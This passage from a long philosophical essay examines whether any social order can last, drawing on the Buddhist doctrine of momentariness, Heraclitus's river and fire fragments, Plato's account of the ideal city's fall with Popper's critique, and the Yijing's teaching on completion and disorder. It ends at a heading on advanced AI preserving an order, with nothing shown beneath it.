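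The same seed can thus be able to produce a sprout at one time and unable at another, depending on what surrounds it. Buddhists objected that if a seed already had the nature of producing a sprout immediately, even "a hundred divine curses" could not stop it. Udayana agreed, but asked for proof that seeds have any such nature. Water and soil, which anyone can see, explain the difference.

Ratnakīrti explained the other causes differently. He held that the last momentary seed before the sprout has a special effectiveness, which it owes to the moments that led up to it, and that no seed waits for water. Mookerjee's *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux* reports a difficult objection. If water can do nothing for a permanent seed, it can do nothing for a momentary one, so each seed should go on producing another seed and never a sprout. A Buddhist could answer that the water makes each new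 momentary seed slightly different from the one before. That is a reasonable description of germination, but "one seed slowly changes" describes it just as well, and no observation of seeds would decide between them.

Hayashi concludes that philosophers inside and outside Buddhism have conclusively refuted the doctrine since the 11th century. No Buddhist answered Udayana, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to the dissolution of Buddhist institutions in India after that century, and calls it doubtful that he persuaded anyone. Udayana's critique seems to defeat the proof from seeds, but it doesn't show that seeds last longer than a moment. Momentariness could still be true without a good argument for it, and someone who already thinks that any change makes a new thing will find the doctrine hard to avoid.

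### Hayashi's revision

Hayashi keeps the doctrine but thinks its idea of causation needs replacing. In Hayashi's view, the traditional account adequately explains how things depend on causes to arise, but assumes that they persist through some power of their own. Under Hayashi's alternative, "catalytic fusion", things depend on conditions to persist just as much as they do to arise. For example, a candle needs a match to start burning, and wax and air for as long as it burns.

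This version is less dramatic than Vasubandhu's and more useful for thinking about institutions. A parliament needs someone to found it, and then it needs members who attend, people who obey its laws and a harvest large enough to feed them all. Anyone who wants to know how long it will last has to look at those conditions. They can't work it out from Vasubandhu's argument, because it implies that soap bubbles, the Roman Senate and everything else perish equally fast by their own nature.

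### How a momentary thing can last

The philosophers of momentariness still had to explain why the world looks so stable. They answered that what people ordinarily call one lasting thing is a series (*santāna*) of momentary things, each causing the next. Modern interpreters often compare the series to a film, in which a quick succession of stills looks like continuous motion. Buddhists needed some such account because they also believed that a deed in one life has effects in another. Vasubandhu explained this without a soul, arguing that the deed starts a chain of causes that eventually leads to the result.

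Suppose that a temple copies a text every New Year's Day and then burns the old copy. After a thousand years, the temple's copy is at most a year old, but visitors can still read what the founders wrote. According to the theory of momentariness, everything persists through replacement as this text does, only at much shorter intervals. If the theory is true, a constitution in force for a thousand years consists of an enormous number of brief stages, each of which brings about another like it. This would disappoint someone who wanted the very same thing to exist throughout, but not a founder who only wanted the laws to stay the same.

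Even if each stage closely resembles the one before it, the last may not resemble the first. If the text has 10,000 characters and the copyists get one more of them wrong each year, each copy is 99.99% identical to the previous one. But after a thousand years a tenth of the text is wrong, and after ten thousand years all of it could be. The temple could keep several copies and correct each against the others, which is roughly what digital storage does. The text's survival depends far more on such correction than on whether paper is momentary.

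Gaps in the sequence of moments are another danger. Vasubandhu worried about meditators who enter a state in which all six kinds of consciousness stop. If a moment of consciousness can only come from an earlier one of the same kind, these meditators should never regain consciousness. The Yogācāra school, which he is said to have joined later, solved this with a hidden "store consciousness" that continues underneath. An order that people stop practising for a generation has a similar problem, which an archive of its laws could solve in a similar way.

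In verses that Jha translates, Śāntarakṣita also says that the breaking up of a series has no cause, because it isn't a positive event. But the appearance of something dissimilar, such as potsherds in place of a pot, does have a cause, and doesn't happen until that cause is present. So although each momentary pot perishes by itself, the sherds appear only when a hammer strikes. By the same reasoning, a constitution's stages would go on producing similar stages until something such as an invasion, a revolt or a run of copying errors intervened. Neither proof implies that this must happen within a thousand years, or within any number of years.

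Buddhist philosophers had no objection to infinite series. They thought the universe had no beginning, so they accepted chains of causes without one. Dharmakīrti's definition of existence makes a complete ending harder to explain than an endless continuation. Chakrabarti points out that the last member of a series would produce nothing, so by that definition it would be unreal. The member before it would then have produced nothing real, so it would be unreal too, and so on back through the whole series. One way out is to say that the series continues even in nirvana, as an unending succession of pure states.

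Even the most radical Buddhist theory of impermanence is therefore compatible with a social order that people renew forever. Early Buddhists did expect every city to end, because of the seven suns and because whatever keeps a city going is impermanent. The proof that a city lasts only a moment gives no further reason to expect the series of momentary cities to stop.

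## Heraclitus on constant change within fixed limits

The phrase "everything flows", often used to sum up Heraclitus's philosophy, appears in none of his surviving fragments. Later authors preserved the fragments by quoting them, sometimes from memory. Scholars cite them by number, with a B in front, from Hermann Diels's collection, revised by Walther Kranz. Three of the fragments mention a river, and they can't all be accurate quotations.

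### The river sayings

In fragment B12, Heraclitus writes that "on those stepping into rivers staying the same other and other waters flow". In B49a, we step and do not step into the same rivers, and we are and are not. B91, which comes from Plutarch, a Greek essayist who lived some six centuries after Heraclitus, is closest to the popular slogan that it is impossible to step twice into the same river. Plato gives a similar version. Both conflict with B12, because anyone can step twice into a river that stays the same.

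The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts only B12 as a real quotation, as Karl Reinhardt, G. S. Kirk and Miroslav Marcovich did before it. B12 is in Heraclitus's own Ionic dialect and has the kind of ambiguity he liked, since "the same" can describe either the rivers or the people. B49a is in the Attic dialect of Athens, and its two halves don't connect grammatically. Plutarch was famous for quoting from memory. Marcovich showed how someone who misread B12 could arrive at the "not twice" version.

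The classicist Charles Kahn disagreed. Marshall (2006), a blogger who finds Kahn's case compelling, reports the argument that Plato's and Plutarch's independent paraphrases agree, so Heraclitus almost certainly wrote something like them. But Plutarch was a Platonist who knew Plato's dialogues, so his paraphrase may not be independent. Marshall also accuses the other scholars of deciding in advance that Heraclitus mentioned a river only once. That is a little unfair, because the dialect of B49a is a different kind of evidence.

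Scholars also dispute what B12 is about. The editor Serge Mouraviev adds a sentence about souls, which would limit the saying to psychology, and we could then learn little from it about cities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Heraclitus* objects that the added sentence's word for "exhale" doesn't otherwise appear in Greek until Aristotle. Leonardo Tarán (1989) also thinks that Heraclitus used the river for a more general purpose.

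In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Graham interprets Heraclitus as saying that a river stays the same because its waters change. If they stopped flowing, there would be a lake or a dry bed instead. A human body likewise stays alive by taking in food and replacing its material. Graham concludes that some things last only through constant turnover, and that this is arguably true of everything. His reading is almost the opposite of the traditional one, which goes back to Plato and holds that nothing stays the same.

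Tarán defends the traditional view and takes Heraclitus to mean that no individual thing is stable or permanent, because each will eventually be destroyed and become something else. This conflicts with Graham's interpretation less than it seems to, since a river can stay the same for ten thousand years by changing its water and still eventually dry up. The real conflict is with the view that nothing stays the same even briefly.

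On Graham's interpretation, Heraclitus calls a river the same river even though its water keeps changing. The Buddhist philosophers of momentariness would agree that the water changes but would call the river a series of momentary things.

### Fire, the sun and strife

In fragment B30, Heraclitus calls the world-order everlasting and says that no god or human made it. He describes it as an "everliving fire, kindling in measures and being quenched in measures". The measures are the fixed proportions within which change takes place.

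In B31, fire turns into sea, and then half of the sea turns into earth and half into a fiery kind of storm. When earth turns back into sea, it fills the same measure as before. If a hundred jars of sea become earth, that earth will later become a hundred jars of sea, though not the same water. Graham calls this a primitive law of conservation in his other article, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In B90, Heraclitus compares fire to gold, which people give and receive in exchange for goods, so the materials keep changing while the rate of exchange stays fixed.

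Aristotle and the Stoics thought that Heraclitus's world periodically burned up and began again, much as in the Buddha's story of the seven suns. Graham finds this hard to reconcile with fragment B30, where Heraclitus writes that the world-order always was and always will be. If so, only portions of it can burn at any one time. Heraclitus would then believe in a permanent order that nobody designed or has to maintain.

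In B94, Heraclitus writes that the sun will not overstep its measures, since otherwise the Furies, the helpers of Justice, would find it out. Here a measure is a boundary as well as a proportion. The sun moves all day and its path shifts with the seasons, but it always stays within limits.

Justice appears again in B80, where Heraclitus calls war common and strife justice. He was probably criticising Anaximander of Miletus, an earlier philosopher who thought of cosmic justice as punishment for powers that overstep their bounds. According to Graham, Heraclitus saw justice as the whole pattern in which opposites dominate in turn, as day and night do.

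Aristotle reports that Heraclitus also criticised Homer for the wish that strife might disappear from among gods and men, because there would be no harmony without high and low notes, and no animals without female and male. Heraclitus meant harmful conflict as well as harmless contrasts like these. In B53 he calls war the father and king of all, and says it has made some people slaves and others free.

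Heraclitus's most everyday example is a drink of barley, grated cheese and wine. In B125, he observes that it separates unless someone stirs it. The mixture exists only because it is kept moving, since without stirring the barley would soon sink to the bottom of the wine.

### What the fragments imply for a city

According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, one of the three parts of Heraclitus's book dealt with politics. Little of it survives. Heraclitus writes in B44 that the people should fight for their laws as they would for their city wall. He adds in B114 that one divine law nourishes all human laws, and that it "prevails as far as it will" and suffices for all. Graham thinks this law is probably continuous with the laws that govern the cosmos and maintain justice through opposition.

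Together, the fragments suggest that a city stays stable through motion and tension, under a law that doesn't change. This counts against a fixed state and is closer to a fixed rule for change, although citizens neither wrote the divine law nor have the power to repeal it. (The *Yijing* also describes changes that follow a constant pattern.)

But a law of this kind can't keep any particular city standing. A drink that separates obeys the laws of nature as fully as one that stays mixed. If the divine law is the law of the cosmos, a city that tears itself apart presumably obeys it too. In B102, Heraclitus writes that to god all things are fair, good and just, although people suppose some are unjust. From god's point of view, a ruined city might be no worse than a flourishing one.

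Heraclitus's remark that the barley drink separates unless it is stirred has a more practical use. Rival parties, independent courts and public arguments might do the stirring for a city. A ruler who silenced all opposition to preserve the constitution would be stopping the movement that holds the city together. But civil war is also strife, and the fragments don't explain how to distinguish a useful conflict from a ruinous one. The sun's measures suggest a partial answer, that rivals should compete within limits that someone enforces.

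It also isn't obvious that a city resembles the drink. Some mixtures don't need stirring. Bronze, for example, is a mixture of copper and tin that stays mixed for thousands of years. Graham describes Heraclitus's method as offering an example that suggests a general principle. An example can help us find a hypothesis, but it does little to prove it. A city does resemble a river in that its people die and others must replace them, but finding out whether it also needs conflict would require studying cities themselves.

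Heraclitus did not admire political argument. He thought one good man was worth ten thousand others. When the Ephesians banished Hermodorus, their ablest citizen, Heraclitus wrote that every adult among them should hang himself and leave the city to the children.

### Cratylus and total flux

Cratylus, a later follower of Heraclitus, took the doctrine much further. Aristotle reports that Cratylus criticised Heraclitus for saying that nobody could step twice into the same river, because he thought nobody could do it even once. In the end Cratylus decided that it wasn't right to say anything, and only moved his finger.

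Plato, in *Theaetetus* (1921 translation), has Socrates examine this extreme kind of flux. Theaetetus, a young mathematician, has defined knowledge as perception. Flux seems to protect the definition, because if the perceiver and the object are both new at every moment, no later perception can show that an earlier one was wrong. Socrates argues as follows:

1. There are two kinds of motion: change of place, and alteration, such as turning from white to black.
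2. If things only changed place, we could still describe them, for example as white things flowing past.
3. If they also alter all the time, the whiteness is turning into another colour while we speak, so we can't name it accurately.
4. Seeing is turning into something else too, so we have no more reason to call it seeing than not seeing.
5. "Knowledge is perception" is therefore no more correct than its denial, and every answer to every question is equally correct.

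Socrates adds that the believers in flux shouldn't even say "thus" or "not thus", because these words are too fixed. He suggests "nohow".

Many interpreters take the argument to show that total flux would make language impossible. David Sedley (2003), in *The Collapse of Language*, thinks it shows only that total flux would rule out dialectic, Socrates' method of seeking definitions by question and answer. Plato's Heracliteans had already chosen to give up words such as "is" and "this", and talked in riddles. They might happily accept that their statements were no more true than false. But Theaetetus can't use total flux to defend his definition, because in a world of total flux there are no definitions.

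Even in this narrower form, the argument needs change to be large as well as constant. An aeroplane's position changes at every instant, yet "it is over France" can stay true for an hour. A wall that is slowly turning yellow stays white long enough for "that wall is white" to still be true when the speaker finishes saying it. Step 3 works only if the colour leaves the whole range that "white" covers before the speaker has finished, and constant change in every respect doesn't imply that it will.

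Plato, in *Cratylus* (1926 translation), applies similar reasoning to knowledge. If a thing never stays in the same state, it becomes something else just as someone approaches to learn about it. And if knowledge itself is always changing into something else, there will be no knowledge and nobody to have it. But Socrates says that the theory of flux may or may not be true, and Cratylus leaves still thinking that Heraclitus was probably right.

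If the argument is right, we must either accept that some things are stable or give up knowledge, and most people would choose the first. But knowledge doesn't obviously require anything as permanent as the things Socrates contrasts with flux, such as absolute beauty, which is always the same. A doctor can know that a patient has a fever even if the fever will be gone in a week.

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle replies to the Heracliteans that a thing losing a quality still has some of it, so there is something to describe even during a change. He also distinguishes change in quantity from change in quality, and argues that even if a thing's quantity never stays constant, we know it by its form. A growing child, for instance, can gain weight every month and remain recognisably human. This fits Graham's river, which keeps its form while the amount and identity of its water change.

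His other replies are weaker. He accuses his opponents of judging the whole universe by the small region around us, where things come to be and perish, while he believes the heavens do neither. Astronomers have since seen stars explode, so the region around us is more typical than he thought. He also insists that something has a changeless nature, but he mostly refers to arguments he made elsewhere.

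Total flux, even if true, would not help someone who doubts that a perfect order could last. No republic would stay the same long enough for anyone to say that it had stood for two centuries or that it had fallen. The refutation of total flux doesn't help the order's designer much either, because it only requires things to stay the same long enough for us to talk about them, not for a million years.

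### Why Plato's best city falls

Plato thought the philosopher-ruled city in his *Republic* was the best possible, yet he has Socrates explain how it would fall. Socrates attributes the explanation to the Muses, who tease their listeners as though they were children. They begin with the principle that everything that comes into being must perish, so even a city as well made as this one will not last forever (546a). This is nearly the same as the early Buddhist rule that whatever has an origin has an end.

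In the Muses' account, the rulers arrange when couples should have children. The right season depends on a number, which the Muses describe so obscurely that Cicero used it as a byword for obscurity. Many modern interpreters calculate it as 12,960,000, which is both 3,600 × 3,600 and 4,800 × 2,700. The rulers are wise, but they rely on reasoning combined with observation, and one day they get the season wrong.

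The children born at the wrong time are worse than their parents. The best of them still come to power, and they neglect first music and poetry, then physical training. Their successors can no longer tell who is fit to rule. Some rulers want land and money while others want to return to the old ways, and they compromise by dividing the land among themselves and enslaving the citizens they used to protect. The resulting state resembles Sparta, and it is followed by oligarchy, then democracy, then tyranny.

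As with the Buddha's eighth king, the trouble starts when one generation has to replace another. Unlike that king, Plato's rulers still care about their duties, but they make an honest mistake in a calculation that nobody could get right forever.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle objects that Plato "mentions no cause of change which peculiarly affects the first, or perfect state". Plato says only that nothing lasts and that nature sometimes produces people whom no education can make good. Aristotle thinks Plato is probably right about such people, but asks why they should be a special problem for the ideal city, since every city has them. He also asks why things that began at different times should all change together, and whether a city founded the day before the cycle turned would fall along with the old ones.

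The first objection isn't entirely fair. Plato did name a weakness peculiar to his design, since a mistake about the breeding season can ruin only a city that plans its births. But the general principle adds nothing to that explanation, because it applies equally to other cities, such as Sparta and Athens, and to objects such as clay pots. The story of the missed season is more useful because in it the whole city depends on a task its rulers can't perform reliably.

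### Popper on arresting change

In the first volume of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper argues that Plato regarded social change as decay and designed a state to stop it. Controlled breeding, censorship and strict separation of classes would all help to keep the rulers united, which mattered because Plato thought that revolutions begin with a split among rulers. Popper preferred piecemeal reform to redesigning a whole society.

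Popper traced the problem back to Heraclitus, whom he saw as an aristocrat watching an old social order collapse. He suspected that people who have lost a stable world console themselves by believing that an unchanging law governs change. This may explain why someone would find Heraclitus's fragment B114 comforting, but it has no bearing on whether the fragment is true.

Good evidence supports Popper's view of Plato's design. The guardians in the *Republic* must prevent innovation in music and physical training, because new styles of music unsettle the laws. In the *Laws*, Plato's last dialogue, the main speaker admires the Egyptians for painting and carving in the same styles for ten thousand years, which is about as close as Plato comes to praising a fixed state.

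Dorothea Frede rejected Popper's claim that Plato held a theory of historical decline in *Plato, Popper, and Historicism* (1996). The *Republic* partly supports her. Socrates pairs each bad constitution with a type of person, and says he wants to compare the most just person with the most unjust to see which is happier. He never says what comes after tyranny, which anyone proposing a law of history would need to explain.

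This reply doesn't answer Popper's main charge, though, because Plato could have wanted to prevent change without believing that history follows a law. The passage about the Muses qualifies the charge more, because Plato thought even his best city could only delay change. In the *Laws*, he compares a lawgiver to a painter who wants a picture to keep its beauty and so has to leave a successor who can repair what time has damaged and correct the original mistakes. Popper's description fits the Egyptian sculptors much better than it fits this painter.

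## The Yijing on why completion is followed by disorder

The *Yijing* began as a handbook for diviners in early China, whom rulers could consult about decisions such as whether to start a war or whom to marry. Its oldest layer is a set of figures made of lines, which tradition credits to the mythical ruler Fu Xi. An unbroken line stands for yang, the active force, and a broken line for yin, the passive one. Three lines make one of eight trigrams, and two trigrams make a hexagram.

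The second layer consists of a short statement for each hexagram and one for each of its six lines. Tradition credits these to King Wen and the Duke of Zhou, whose family overthrew the Shang dynasty. Several centuries later, scholars added the Ten Wings, seven commentaries in ten parts. Four matter most here. The *Judgment* comments on the hexagram statements, and the *Image* draws a practical lesson from each figure. The *Sequence of the Hexagrams* explains their order. The *Great Commentary* is a general treatise on change.

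Most of the book's general claims about change come from the Ten Wings. The older statements are terse, and translators disagree about what kind of writing they are. Legge's version, in *The Sacred Books of China* (1882), reads like moral advice, with phrases such as "progress and success" and "firm and correct". A recent translation by Geoffrey Redmond has "make a small offering" and "beneficial to divine" in the same places, and reads more like a Bronze Age diviner's notes. Morales (2018) prints both versions in the online edition *63. Ki Zi [After Completion]*.

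### How a diviner reads a hexagram

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the traditional method, in which diviners start with 50 yarrow stalks and set one aside. They divide the other 49 at random into two heaps, take one stalk from the right-hand heap, count off both heaps in fours and remove the remainders. Then they gather the stalks that are left and do the same twice more. Each round counts as two or three, depending on how many stalks they removed, so the three rounds add up to a number from six to nine.

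An odd total gives an unbroken line and an even total a broken one. A total of six or nine also makes the line a moving one, which is about to turn into its opposite. The diviner repeats the procedure for each of the six lines, working upwards from the bottom. Each line has roughly a one-in-four chance of moving, so about 82% of readings contain at least one moving line. In those readings, the moving lines produce a second hexagram for the diviner to consider.

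Suppose a king who has just won a long war asks whether his kingdom is safe, and the totals are 7, 8, 7, 6, 7 and 8, which give hexagram 63, Ferrying Complete. The diviner reads its statement, which says there will be good fortune at first and disorder at the end. Only the fourth line is moving, so the diviner also reads the statement for that line, which describes someone who keeps rags ready in case his boat leaks and stays on guard all day. Changing the fourth line from broken to unbroken gives hexagram 49, Radical Change, which commentators associate with the overthrow of a dynasty.

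A sensible king would probably conclude that he should look for leaks, but he could not learn from the stalks whether to look in the treasury or the army. According to the encyclopedia, interpreting the result, which the inquirer did with the help of experts, was the most important step.

### Ferrying Complete and Ferrying Incomplete

A line is in its proper place if it is unbroken (yang) in position 1, 3 or 5, or broken (yin) in position 2, 4 or 6, counting from the bottom. Lines 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6 form pairs, and a pair corresponds if one line is yang and the other yin.

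| Position | Proper line | 63, Ferrying Complete | 64, Ferrying Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (top) | yin | ━━ ━━ | ━━━━━ |
| 5 | yang | ━━━━━ | ━━ ━━ |
| 4 | yin | ━━ ━━ | ━━━━━ |
| 3 | yang | ━━━━━ | ━━ ━━ |
| 2 | yin | ━━ ━━ | ━━━━━ |
| 1 (bottom) | yang | ━━━━━ | ━━ ━━ |

Each position has one proper kind of line, so only one of the 64 hexagrams has every line in place, and only one has every line out of place. In both hexagrams, all three pairs of lines correspond.

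Ferrying Complete is the only perfectly arranged figure, yet in Legge's translation, reproduced in Chinese Text Project's *Ji Ji*, it brings success only in small matters, and "there may be disorder in the end". Legge added the word "may". The Chinese has four characters, "beginning lucky, end disorder", and the four other translators in Morales's edition all make the disorder definite.

In a single sentence of the *Judgment*, the commentator says disorder follows because people stop making an effort and because the course that led to order has run out. A ruler could prevent the first cause by never stopping, but more of the same effort won't help if the course itself has run out.

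The *Image* advises the superior man to think of trouble in advance and guard against it, which suggests that effort can help. The line statements mostly recommend caution too. A driver drags back his wheel, and a woman who has lost her carriage screen should wait for it to turn up instead of chasing it. A king spends three years subduing a distant region, and he should not employ petty men to do it. A neighbour's small, sincere offering earns more blessing than a slaughtered ox. Only the last line is plainly a bad omen. Someone has gone into water over his head, and the commentator asks how that could go on for long.

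The structure of the hexagrams suggests another reason for the bad ending. Because 63 is the only hexagram with every line in its proper place, changing any of its lines makes it less orderly, while changing any line of 64 puts that line in its proper place. In general, a perfect arrangement can only get worse if it changes, but this doesn't show that it has to change.

That premise comes from the *Sequence of the Hexagrams*, which explains many of the transitions by claiming that no condition can last forever. In Chinese Text Project's *Xu Gua*, relaxation leads to losses, which is believable, since people who relax tend to get careless. The text also claims that diminution, if it goes on long enough, is sure to bring increase. This is less believable, since a shop that loses customers every month is more likely to close than to recover.

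The statement for hexagram 64 describes a young fox that has almost crossed a stream when its tail gets wet. According to the *Judgment*, as translated in Chinese Text Project's *Wei Ji*, the fox fails to sustain to the end what it began. The commentator adds that although the lines are all in the wrong places, they still respond to one another, so the situation has some promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this situation to the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted supply chains without destroying the system of trade behind them.

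In a note that Morales reproduces in *64. Wei Zi [Before Completion]*, Legge reports that some readers wished the book had ended with hexagram 63, with human affairs in good order. He replies that this would not suit a book of change, in which he finds "no idea of a perfect and abiding state". The final position of hexagram 64 is weaker support for this than it seems, because a silk manuscript from a tomb of 168 BCE at Mawangdui, in southern China, has the same hexagrams in a different order and ends with Increase (42). But the forecast for Ferrying Complete (63) supports Legge regardless of where the hexagram appears.

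### Peace, Obstruction and the calendar

Hexagrams 11 and 12 are a similar pair. Peace (11) has three unbroken lines below three broken ones, and Obstruction (12), also translated as "Standstill", has the reverse. Three unbroken lines represent heaven and three broken ones represent earth, so Peace has heaven underneath, which looks upside down. The usual explanation is that yang (heaven) rises and yin (earth) sinks, so they meet in Peace and move apart in Obstruction.

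The statement for the third line of Peace, in the Chinese Text Project translation, says that there is "no state of peace that is not liable to be disturbed". It adds that a person who stays firm and correct will make no mistake, needn't be sad about the change to come, and may enjoy the present happiness for a long time. Chinese Text Project's *Tai (Hexagram 11)* gives a comment by Jing Fang, a 1st-century BCE scholar, who thought that yang must not grow to its extreme, because Obstruction then forms. On this view, disorder results from excess, which a ruler might be able to restrain.

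Scholars of the Han dynasty (202 BCE to 220 CE) also placed Peace and Obstruction in a cycle of twelve "waxing and waning" hexagrams, one for each month of the lunar calendar. Yu Fan (164–233) gave the cycle its finished form. Yang lines enter from below until they fill the hexagram, and then yin lines do the same.

| Yang lines | Month and hexagram | Yin lines | Month and hexagram |
|---|---|---|---|
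| 1 | 11th: Return (24) | 1 | 5th: Encounter (44) |
| 2 | 12th: Overseeing (19) | 2 | 6th: Withdraw (33) |
| 3 | 1st: Peace (11) | 3 | 7th: Obstruction (12) |
| 4 | 2nd: Great Strength (34) | 4 | 8th: Viewing (20) |
| 5 | 3rd: Resolution (43) | 5 | 9th: Peeling (23) |
| 6 | 4th: The Creative (1) | 6 | 10th: The Receptive (2) |

After the tenth month, the cycle begins again with Return. The cycle fits the year well, because the first yang line appears in the eleventh month, when the winter solstice falls and the days start to lengthen, and the first yin line appears in the fifth, when the summer solstice falls and they start to shorten.

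The cycle is a much less reliable guide to politics. In the calendar, Peace turns into Obstruction after six months, but real periods of peace have lasted anywhere from a few weeks to a couple of centuries. The days shorten on schedule because the Earth orbits the Sun on a tilted axis, and nothing comparable sets a date for the end of a good reign. The calendar shows that some opposites alternate regularly, and Han scholars assumed that the fortunes of families and states did too.

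### Lasting by changing

The *Yijing*'s most positive teaching about change is a nine-character line in the *Great Commentary*: when something is exhausted it changes, by changing it gets through, and by getting through it lasts. The passage explains the success of three legendary rulers, Huang Di, Yao and Shun, who made changes at the right time so that the people did not grow weary.

The surrounding passage in *Xi Ci II* (Chinese Text Project) is a history of inventions. People lived in caves and in the open until wise rulers gave them houses. They buried the dead under brushwood, and later in coffins. They kept records with knotted cords, and later in writing, which made it easier to supervise officials. In each case the need stayed the same while the means improved. This looks like an order with fixed values, or at least fixed purposes.

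The author chose only successful examples, though. A mining town also changes when its ore runs out, but often its residents leave and it is abandoned. Change may be necessary but not sufficient for something to last. And the character for "lasts" (*jiu*) means for a long time, not forever, so even the successes may not be permanent.

In another passage of the *Great Commentary*, the Master, presumably Confucius, says that a ruler should not forget danger when he is safe, or disorder when his state is in order. He quotes a line from the hexagram Obstruction in which the worry "Shall I perish? shall I perish?" secures the state as if it were tied to a clump of mulberry trees. A forecast of disorder, if the ruler believes it, can thus help to delay the disorder.

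Hexagram 32, Perseverance, is about how things last. In the translation in Chinese Text Project's *恆*, the *Judgment* says that the four seasons can go on producing things because they change, and that a movement begins again when it is spent. But in the *Image*, the superior man "stands firm, and does not change his method". The two comments are compatible if the method covers more than one kind of action, as when a farmer sows every spring and harvests every autumn.

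The statement for the bottom line of the hexagram Perseverance warns that wanting to last too deeply brings misfortune, and the *Image* explains that the person has sought permanence at the beginning. A founder who made every clause of a constitution unamendable on its first day would be an example.

Cheng Yi, an 11th-century philosopher, drew a stronger conclusion from this hexagram, writing in his commentary that whatever is fixed cannot be constant. Even mountains change, he wrote, and the only constant way is to change with the times. This resembles Graham's reading of Heraclitus, on which a river stays the same river because its water changes.

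Cheng Yi's claim holds for rivers and seasons but seems too broad. Bronze vessels from the Shang dynasty have kept their shape for three thousand years in sealed tombs, mainly because nobody used them. A government can't be isolated like this, because it has to deal with floods, new neighbours and the deaths of its officials. Rigidity is dangerous because of this contact with a changing world. Mountains and vessels show that things can also last by changing slowly, and Cheng Yi gives no reason why an institution in a very stable world would need to change quickly.

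### The three meanings of *yi*

The *yi* in *Yijing* usually means "change". The *Qian Zuodu*, a Han text on the first hexagram by an unknown writer, gives it three meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as the variety of change (*bianyi*), the constancy in change (*buyi*) and being at ease with change (*yijian*). The second looks like a contradiction, since *buyi* literally means "not change". The same character can also mean "easy", so the third is partly a pun.

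The writer resolved it by distinguishing positions from whatever occupies them for a time. His examples of unchanging positions are heaven above and earth below, the ruler facing south and his ministers facing north, and the father sitting while the son bows. Kings can therefore die and dynasties can fall while the position of king remains.

He put two different kinds of constancy in one list. Heaven will be above the earth whatever people do, but the ruler's facing south is a custom that lasts only as long as a court keeps it up, so it is conditioned in the Buddhist sense. By listing them together, he made monarchy seem part of the natural order.

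### An eternal empire

Han rulers wanted to build an empire that would last forever, and their scholars used the *Book of Changes* to support this aim. They focused on the regularity of change. The seasons and months repeat without fail, and the scholars thought human life had the same order. So an emperor who kept the human world in step with heaven could expect his rule to last as long as heaven does. This also gave him a better claim to the throne than having the largest army.

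The best-known advocate of such views, Dong Zhongshu (about 195–105 BCE), explained the character for "king" (王) as three horizontal strokes for heaven, humanity and earth, joined by a vertical stroke for the king. In an answer to Emperor Wu, he wrote that the Way comes from heaven and does not change because heaven does not change.

Dong wanted to reform the government. He compared a badly run state to a zither so out of tune that it has to be restrung. He thought a dynasty that inherits a well-ordered state should carry on as before, but one that inherits disorder must reform. In his view, earlier dynasties had different policies because each had to correct different faults. So he believed that laws could change to meet a permanent standard.

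This position is weak because nothing could count against it. Dong could attribute any successful reign to the ruler's following the Way and any collapse to his departing from it, without ever asking whether the standard itself was at fault.

The commentators' methods had a similar problem. If a hexagram did not fit events, they could swap two of its lines or form new trigrams from its middle lines. For example, swapping the second and fifth lines of Peace produces Ferrying Complete. With enough of these techniques, a scholar could make almost any hexagram fit almost any year, so a good fit was no evidence that the cosmos worked as he thought.

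### Wang Bi and Zhu Xi

The Han dynasty fell in 220, and China broke up into three kingdoms. Wang Bi, who was born six years later and died at 23, wrote a commentary that abandoned the attempt to match the hexagrams to the cosmos. He complained that the Han scholars kept inventing new methods to cover the failures of the old ones. He wrote that words and images are like fish traps, which one can forget after catching the fish.

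Wang Bi treated each hexagram as a separate situation, and its six lines as players or options within it. He didn't think the order of the hexagrams mattered. In Impasse (47), every line describes someone in trouble, such as a man caught among rocks or one locked in a golden carriage. Wang Bi argued that the right decision could still turn the situation into an opportunity. A flourishing situation can likewise turn into a disaster if people act badly. If we read Ferrying Complete this way, the disorder at the end is what tends to happen when people think their work is over, and they can do something about it.

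Zhu Xi (1130–1200), the most influential philosopher of later imperial China, thought that Wang Bi and others had made the book too much like a treatise. He argued that its original purpose was divination and that the hexagrams mattered more than the Ten Wings. But he didn't think that the oracles fixed the future. He took the promise in the statement for Radical Change (49) that remorse will disappear to depend on whether the reader is doing the right thing. Many commentators thought the fourth line of that hexagram described a leader ready to change the regime, but Zhu Xi read it as a warning against rushing to do so.

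The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy clearly prefers Zhu Xi, because he faced uncertainty openly, and it criticizes both the Han scholars and Wang Bi for assuming that they knew everything. This is harsh on Wang Bi, who criticized the Han scholars because he thought human knowledge was limited. He may instead have been too confident that good decisions could rescue any situation.

Candidates for the civil service had to know Wang Bi's commentary on the Yijing under the Tang and Song dynasties, and the Ming and Qing dynasties promoted Zhu Xi's. Emperors who hoped their dynasties would last evidently did not consider the book's teaching about change a threat.

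### How much stays the same

The *Yijing* denies that any state of affairs, good or bad, is final. Obstruction and Ferrying Incomplete, for example, both leave room for improvement. If this denial is correct, it counts against a fixed state, but much less against fixed values or a fixed rule for change, since Dong's standard and the farmer's method both stay the same while people do different things.

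The *Great Commentary* says, in the Chinese Text Project translation, that the lines of the hexagrams move so much that nobody can derive an invariable rule from them, but that a careful student will still find "a constant and standard rule". It adds that the course can't be followed without the proper people. Like Heraclitus's measures, which don't keep any particular city standing, the pattern therefore doesn't maintain a good order on its own.

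Modern interpreters disagree about the pattern's shape. Legge compared the phases of society to the seasons, which return in a circle. Chung-ying Cheng (2023), in *The Philosophy of Change*, describes reality in the *Yijing* as endless regeneration, "not like a circle, but like a spiral". A spiral allows for lasting progress but not for a final stage. The twelve monthly hexagrams clearly form a circle, but the history of inventions fits a spiral better, since people who had houses and writing did not go back to caves and knotted cords.

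Even the spiral has to pass through the same 64 types of situation. Diviners today consult the hexagrams that diviners used almost three thousand years ago, and the system does not allow for a 65th. Anyone who uses the book to predict the fate of a new kind of society must assume that the society is one of the old kinds. That assumption failed for one of the constants in the *Qian Zuodu*, that the ruler faces south while his ministers face north. China has had no such arrangement since its last emperor gave up the throne in 1912.

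## The case that advanced AI could hold an order in place for millions of years

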